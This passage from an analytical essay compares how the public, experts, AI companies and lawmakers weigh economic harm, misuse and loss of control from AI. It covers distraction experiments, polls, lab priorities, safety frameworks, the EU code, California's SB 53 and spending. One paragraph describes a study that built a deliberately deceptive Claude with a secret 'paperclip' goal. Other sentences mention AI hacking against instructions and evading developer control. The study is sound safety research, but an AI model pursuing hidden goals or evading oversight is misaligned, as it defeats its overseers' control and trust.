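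Waiting to act is safer for economic harm than for engineered pandemics. Payroll data arrive every month, and a government can raise unemployment benefits after layoffs begin, though some workers will suffer in the meantime. A government that waits for the first outbreak of an engineered disease will have no time to develop protective equipment and vaccines, so governments have to pay for most of that work before they know whether the threat is real.

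## How attention and money are divided in practice

Preparing for a danger that may never materialise takes money and attention that could go elsewhere. Some critics think talk of human extinction has already drawn effort away from addressing the harm AI does today.

### The claim that one risk distracts from another

The editors of *Nature* made a well-known version of this argument in 2023, when they urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI already poses. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, reports that they called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". The British House of Lords took the milder view that catastrophe was unlikely but possible, and did not want exaggerated fears to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural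 imposition*.

Critics still make this argument. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported that some also say fear of an AI takeover could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the broadcaster that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will shape nearly all the information people receive.

The opposite claim is that everyday controversies crowd out catastrophic risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to making this claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He complains that many American policymakers deny that AI poses any risks, when they aren't entirely distracted by the usual political quarrels. He thinks the public is right to worry about jobs but wrong to worry about how much water data centres use.

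Both claims assume that attention to one risk takes attention away from another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what a critic would have to show. A critic who says that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, for example, needs evidence that the talk caused the investment and that the investment drew effort away from present harms. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction.

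### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

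The table shows how the ratings of people who had read headlines about existential threats differed from those of the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
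|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

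The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made people take immediate harms less seriously. In the first study, they made people take immediate harms slightly more seriously. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

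Only the second study's fall of 0.42 points on the ten-point scale fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one drawn at random. The third study's results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large effect, though the paper's title is more definite than its mixed results.

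"Immediate harms" in these experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses. The reported results can't show whether reading about extinction affects concern about unemployment differently from concern about misuse.

The experiments also have little bearing on legislators, newsrooms or budgets. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate every risk highly. An editor has only one front page, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and ministers hear from the same advisers for years. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* reduce alertness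 to present ones.

### Whether people run out of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that greater concern about one danger leaves less for others. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen et al., 2021) tested this by surveying 1,858 British residents in April 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, and again in June 2020. It found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen.

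*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) found that people paid less attention to climate change as they turned to the pandemic, but did not worry about it less. If the same is true of AI, someone could read and talk about only unemployment or only extinction without becoming less afraid of the other. The distraction claim would then be more plausible for news coverage and political agendas than for public opinion.

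Worries about AI may even reinforce one another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume they do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Americans who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. That does not show that one worry causes the other, since some people may simply distrust technology or the companies that sell it. But it is some evidence against the idea that people who worry about jobs have little worry left for anything else.

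### What Americans worry about

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans whether the growth of AI brought a high risk of various harms. The Pulse of NH reports the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
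| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

The first answer could refer to misuse or loss of control, because either a criminal or an AI agent acting against instructions could do the hacking. Two other polls asked about these risks separately, and in both, people worried more about misuse. In the CBS poll, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same order.

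In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could well be concerned about it without calling the risk high.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on some of these worries than on others. Democrats were more likely to see a high risk of rising inequality (66% against 36%) and, by a smaller margin, of extinction (40% against 24%). But most people in both parties want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. About 80% of Americans called each of these very or extremely important in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). One respondent, a truck driver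 in Minnesota, most feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*.

None of these questions made people choose among the risks. A poll that asked respondents to divide 100 dollars among retraining, defences against cyberattacks and research on controlling AI would reveal more about their priorities than one in which four-fifths can say that every risk is important.

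Public concern is also a poor measure of danger. In Broad and Metz (2026), *AI could possibly end humanity*, James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis points out that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. They worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. Hammitt adds that AI causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. That could lead them to overestimate the risk of losing control of AI in particular, though it doesn't show how large that risk is.

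### How laboratories divide their effort

Anthropic has published more about its priorities than most laboratories, so it is easier to study, but it may not be typical. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a portfolio of research for three possible situations. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are nearly enough to make advanced AI safe, and the main remaining dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a great deal of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and the company's job is to gather evidence of this and warn the world.

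This hedged across risk models, but some of the research could also help show which one was right. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a project from July 2023 in which Evan Hubinger planned to build a deliberately deceptive version of Anthropic's Claude. It would have a public goal and a secret one, which was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. If it did, that would be some evidence for the optimistic view, although Hubinger warned that the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

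The balance has since moved towards work with quicker results. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has turned from trying to explain them completely towards safety work that could be useful sooner. Jack Lindsey announced the change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had earlier described a similar change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. This makes sense for someone who expects dangerous systems soon, but it leaves less effort for slower research that might matter more if those systems arrive later.

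In late 2026, Anthropic also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens of technical staff had already moved. The work included aligning models, monitoring them and protecting their weights from theft, so it addressed both loss of control and misuse. The number of people moved does not show what share of the company's effort goes to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, points instead to the company's $500 billion of deals for computing power and its heavy spending on accelerating AI research.

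Anthropic also studies economic harm. In March 2026 it founded the Anthropic Institute, which plans to study economic disruption and talk with workers who face displacement, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026). The institute combined three existing teams, which test models for dangerous abilities, study AI's effects on society and do economic research. The Insider's *НИИ Anthropic будет изучать влияние ИИ на экономику* describes one of the institute's questions: whether governments could control how fast AI spreads through each sector of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in answering this question because it earns money from the spread of AI.

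### Amodei's five risks

In his January essay, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI system more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. He names five risks and proposes remedies for each.

| Risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| AI systems act against people | Train models on explicit values, study their inner workings, monitor them, publish problems, pass transparency laws |
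| Individuals or small groups use AI for mass destruction | Block help with biological weapons, screen DNA orders, develop vaccines and protective equipment |
| Governments or companies use AI to seize power | Deny chips to China's government, arm democracies with AI, forbid mass surveillance and propaganda at home, watch AI companies closely |
| AI causes unemployment and concentrates wealth | Collect better data, encourage firms to do more with the same staff, reassign workers, increase philanthropy, tax progressively |
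| Rapid progress has harmful side effects | Use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent them |

He gives no probabilities or budget shares, but he ranks some of the risks. He thinks a seizure of power probably deserves substantially more worry than destruction by individuals. Among destructive uses, he puts biological weapons ahead of cyberattacks, because cyberattacks are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with attackers.

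The remedies differ in how much Anthropic must do. It can filter out requests for help with biological weapons, and in some models its filters account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. It cannot tax anyone, and it sells AI to firms that may want to cut staff. Amodei expects the economic remedies to help only temporarily, since he thinks AI will eventually be able to do everything. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Amodei's essay also serves as marketing, because it presents features of Anthropic's models as protection against the dangers it describes. That is a reason to check the remedies against other sources, but it is not evidence that the dangers are invented.

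Later in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned part of this list into a proposal for law. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on these four grounds, so it could not block one for causing job losses, however large. The proposal addresses job losses separately, through wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives to keep staff, training grants and, if the losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support.

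### What company safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models and limiting the dangers it finds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned systems that might undermine human control. Neither framework included a threshold for job losses.

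Whether a framework binds the company may matter more than which risks it lists. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a framework built around a safety roadmap and risk reports every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and the trust that oversees the company get a chance to veto major advances. But Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so thezvi regards it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. A risk listed in such a framework gets regular attention from the people who write the reports, but listing it doesn't guarantee that the company will spend any particular amount on it or stop a release because of it.

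### Which risks the law selects

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. It singles out four systemic risks that developers who follow it must assess and reduce:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law also requires developers to report some losses of control as critical safety incidents, as *Degrees,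 Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) explains.

California's thresholds are far lower than those in the Delphi study of 24 risks, and they imply that lives count for more relative to money. If 50 casualties and $1 billion are equally bad, each casualty counts as $20 million, which is 200 times the $100,000 that the Delphi scale implies for a death.

How much the law covers also depends on how it defines "loss of control". Stix and colleagues distinguish deviations, which people can contain fairly easily, from bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, and strict loss of control, which is permanent and could mean extinction. They note that current definitions differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply the term to a system that operates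 beyond the scope its designers intended. The Medicare intrusion would probably meet that definition, but it falls far short of Bengio and colleagues' definition. A broad definition lets regulators learn from small failures, but dealing with those failures could also fill their time.

Unemployment is not among the European code's four risks. It also does not fit California's definition, because lost wages are not property damage and layoffs across thousands of firms are not a single incident.

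### Who deals with lost jobs

Institutions that long predate advanced AI are responsible for dealing with its economic harms. In France and Canada, central banks, a treasury and a statistics agency have studied AI's effect on employment. Governments already provide retraining and unemployment insurance. To deal with unemployment, a separate AI regulator would have to duplicate much of this work.

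These institutions may still miss the economic harm with the best evidence, which is the employment gap among young Americans. That gap comes mostly from weaker hiring. Unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, so a graduate whom nobody hires usually receives nothing. A large budget for unemployed people may therefore not reach those whom AI affects first.

### What is known about spending

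Public figures for spending on AI risks are sparse, and they don't add up to a total for each kind of risk.

| Source of money | Known figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British government, April 2023 | An initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | Misuse and loss of control, with no fixed split |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | About $40 million planned over five months | Technical safety research, mainly on loss of control |
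| Anthropic, January 2026 | Close to 5% of the cost of running some models | Filters against biological weapons |
| Anthropic's founders, January 2026 | A pledge to give away 80% of their wealth | Not tied to a particular AI risk |

The first two figures are old, and the first covers several years of work. Amodei adds that Anthropic's employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. The company has also contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to thezvi. These sums could exceed everything else in the table, but pledges are not spending, and much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI.

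Some of the most important spending does not appear in any safety budget. If a company spends $5 billion a year running models and 5% of that goes to filters against one kind of misuse, the filters cost $250 million a year. Hospitals and banks pay for cybersecurity without recording how much of it defends against AI, and governments buy vaccines that would help in any epidemic.

Spending on economic harm is even harder to compare. Unemployment benefits move money from taxpayers to recipients, while safety research uses up the time of people and computers that could have done something else. A government that spends 100 times more on benefits than on research therefore does not necessarily care 100 times more about unemployment.

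A better survey of spending would record the year, separate pledges from payments, and divide each grant among economic harm, misuse and loss of control. It would also need a rule for work that serves more than one purpose, such as protecting model weights from theft.

### Comparing these choices with expert rankings

The table sets the top-three choices of the experts in the Delphi study beside the ABC poll and the two sets of rules.

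| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three | Americans who see a high risk | Among the EU code's four | In SB 53's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8%, the most of any risk | 73% (hacking) | Yes | Yes |
| Power centralization | 23.5%, second | Not in the results above | No | No |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1%, third | Not in the results above | Partly, as manipulation | No |
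| Misalignment or loss of control | Below the top five | 33% (extinction) | Yes | Yes |
| Inequality and unemployment | Below the top five | 65% (jobs), 54% (inequality) | No | No |

Experts, the public and lawmakers all rank weapons and cyberattacks high among AI risks. The public's worries about jobs are much greater than is reflected in the rules for AI developers, but there are good reasons to leave jobs out of those rules. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone design a weapon, but not whether it will cause unemployment, which depends on the decisions of thousands of employers and on what other jobs appear.

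Lawmakers give loss of control more attention than the experts' choices would suggest. This could also be sensible, because developers can do far more about loss of control than about most other risks, and no older institution is responsible for it. The Delphi experts also expected ordinary mitigation to work well against misalignment. Their ranking of risks by concern is therefore not evidence that lawmakers chose wrongly.

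It is harder to explain why neither set of rules makes power centralization a main category. That risk came second among the experts' concerns, LeCun considers a version of it the biggest danger, and Amodei ranks it above destruction by individuals. Competition authorities, courts and constitutional limits on the army already restrain people who want too much power, so the gap in the rules may be smaller than it looks. But Amodei and Forethought both fear that AI could help people get around some of these safeguards. Rules against power centralization would also have to restrain governments and AI companies, which have the most influence over the rules.

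Habit also shapes which risks experts focus on. Broad and Metz quote the AI researcher Branton DeMoss, who thinks the discussion of existential risk is still framed as it was before the rise of modern AI. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, says too many thinkers fit every new event into a story they have told for more than a decade. Economists who expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier machines could be doing the same. Where experts' priorities differ from the public's, either group may have failed to adjust to new developments.
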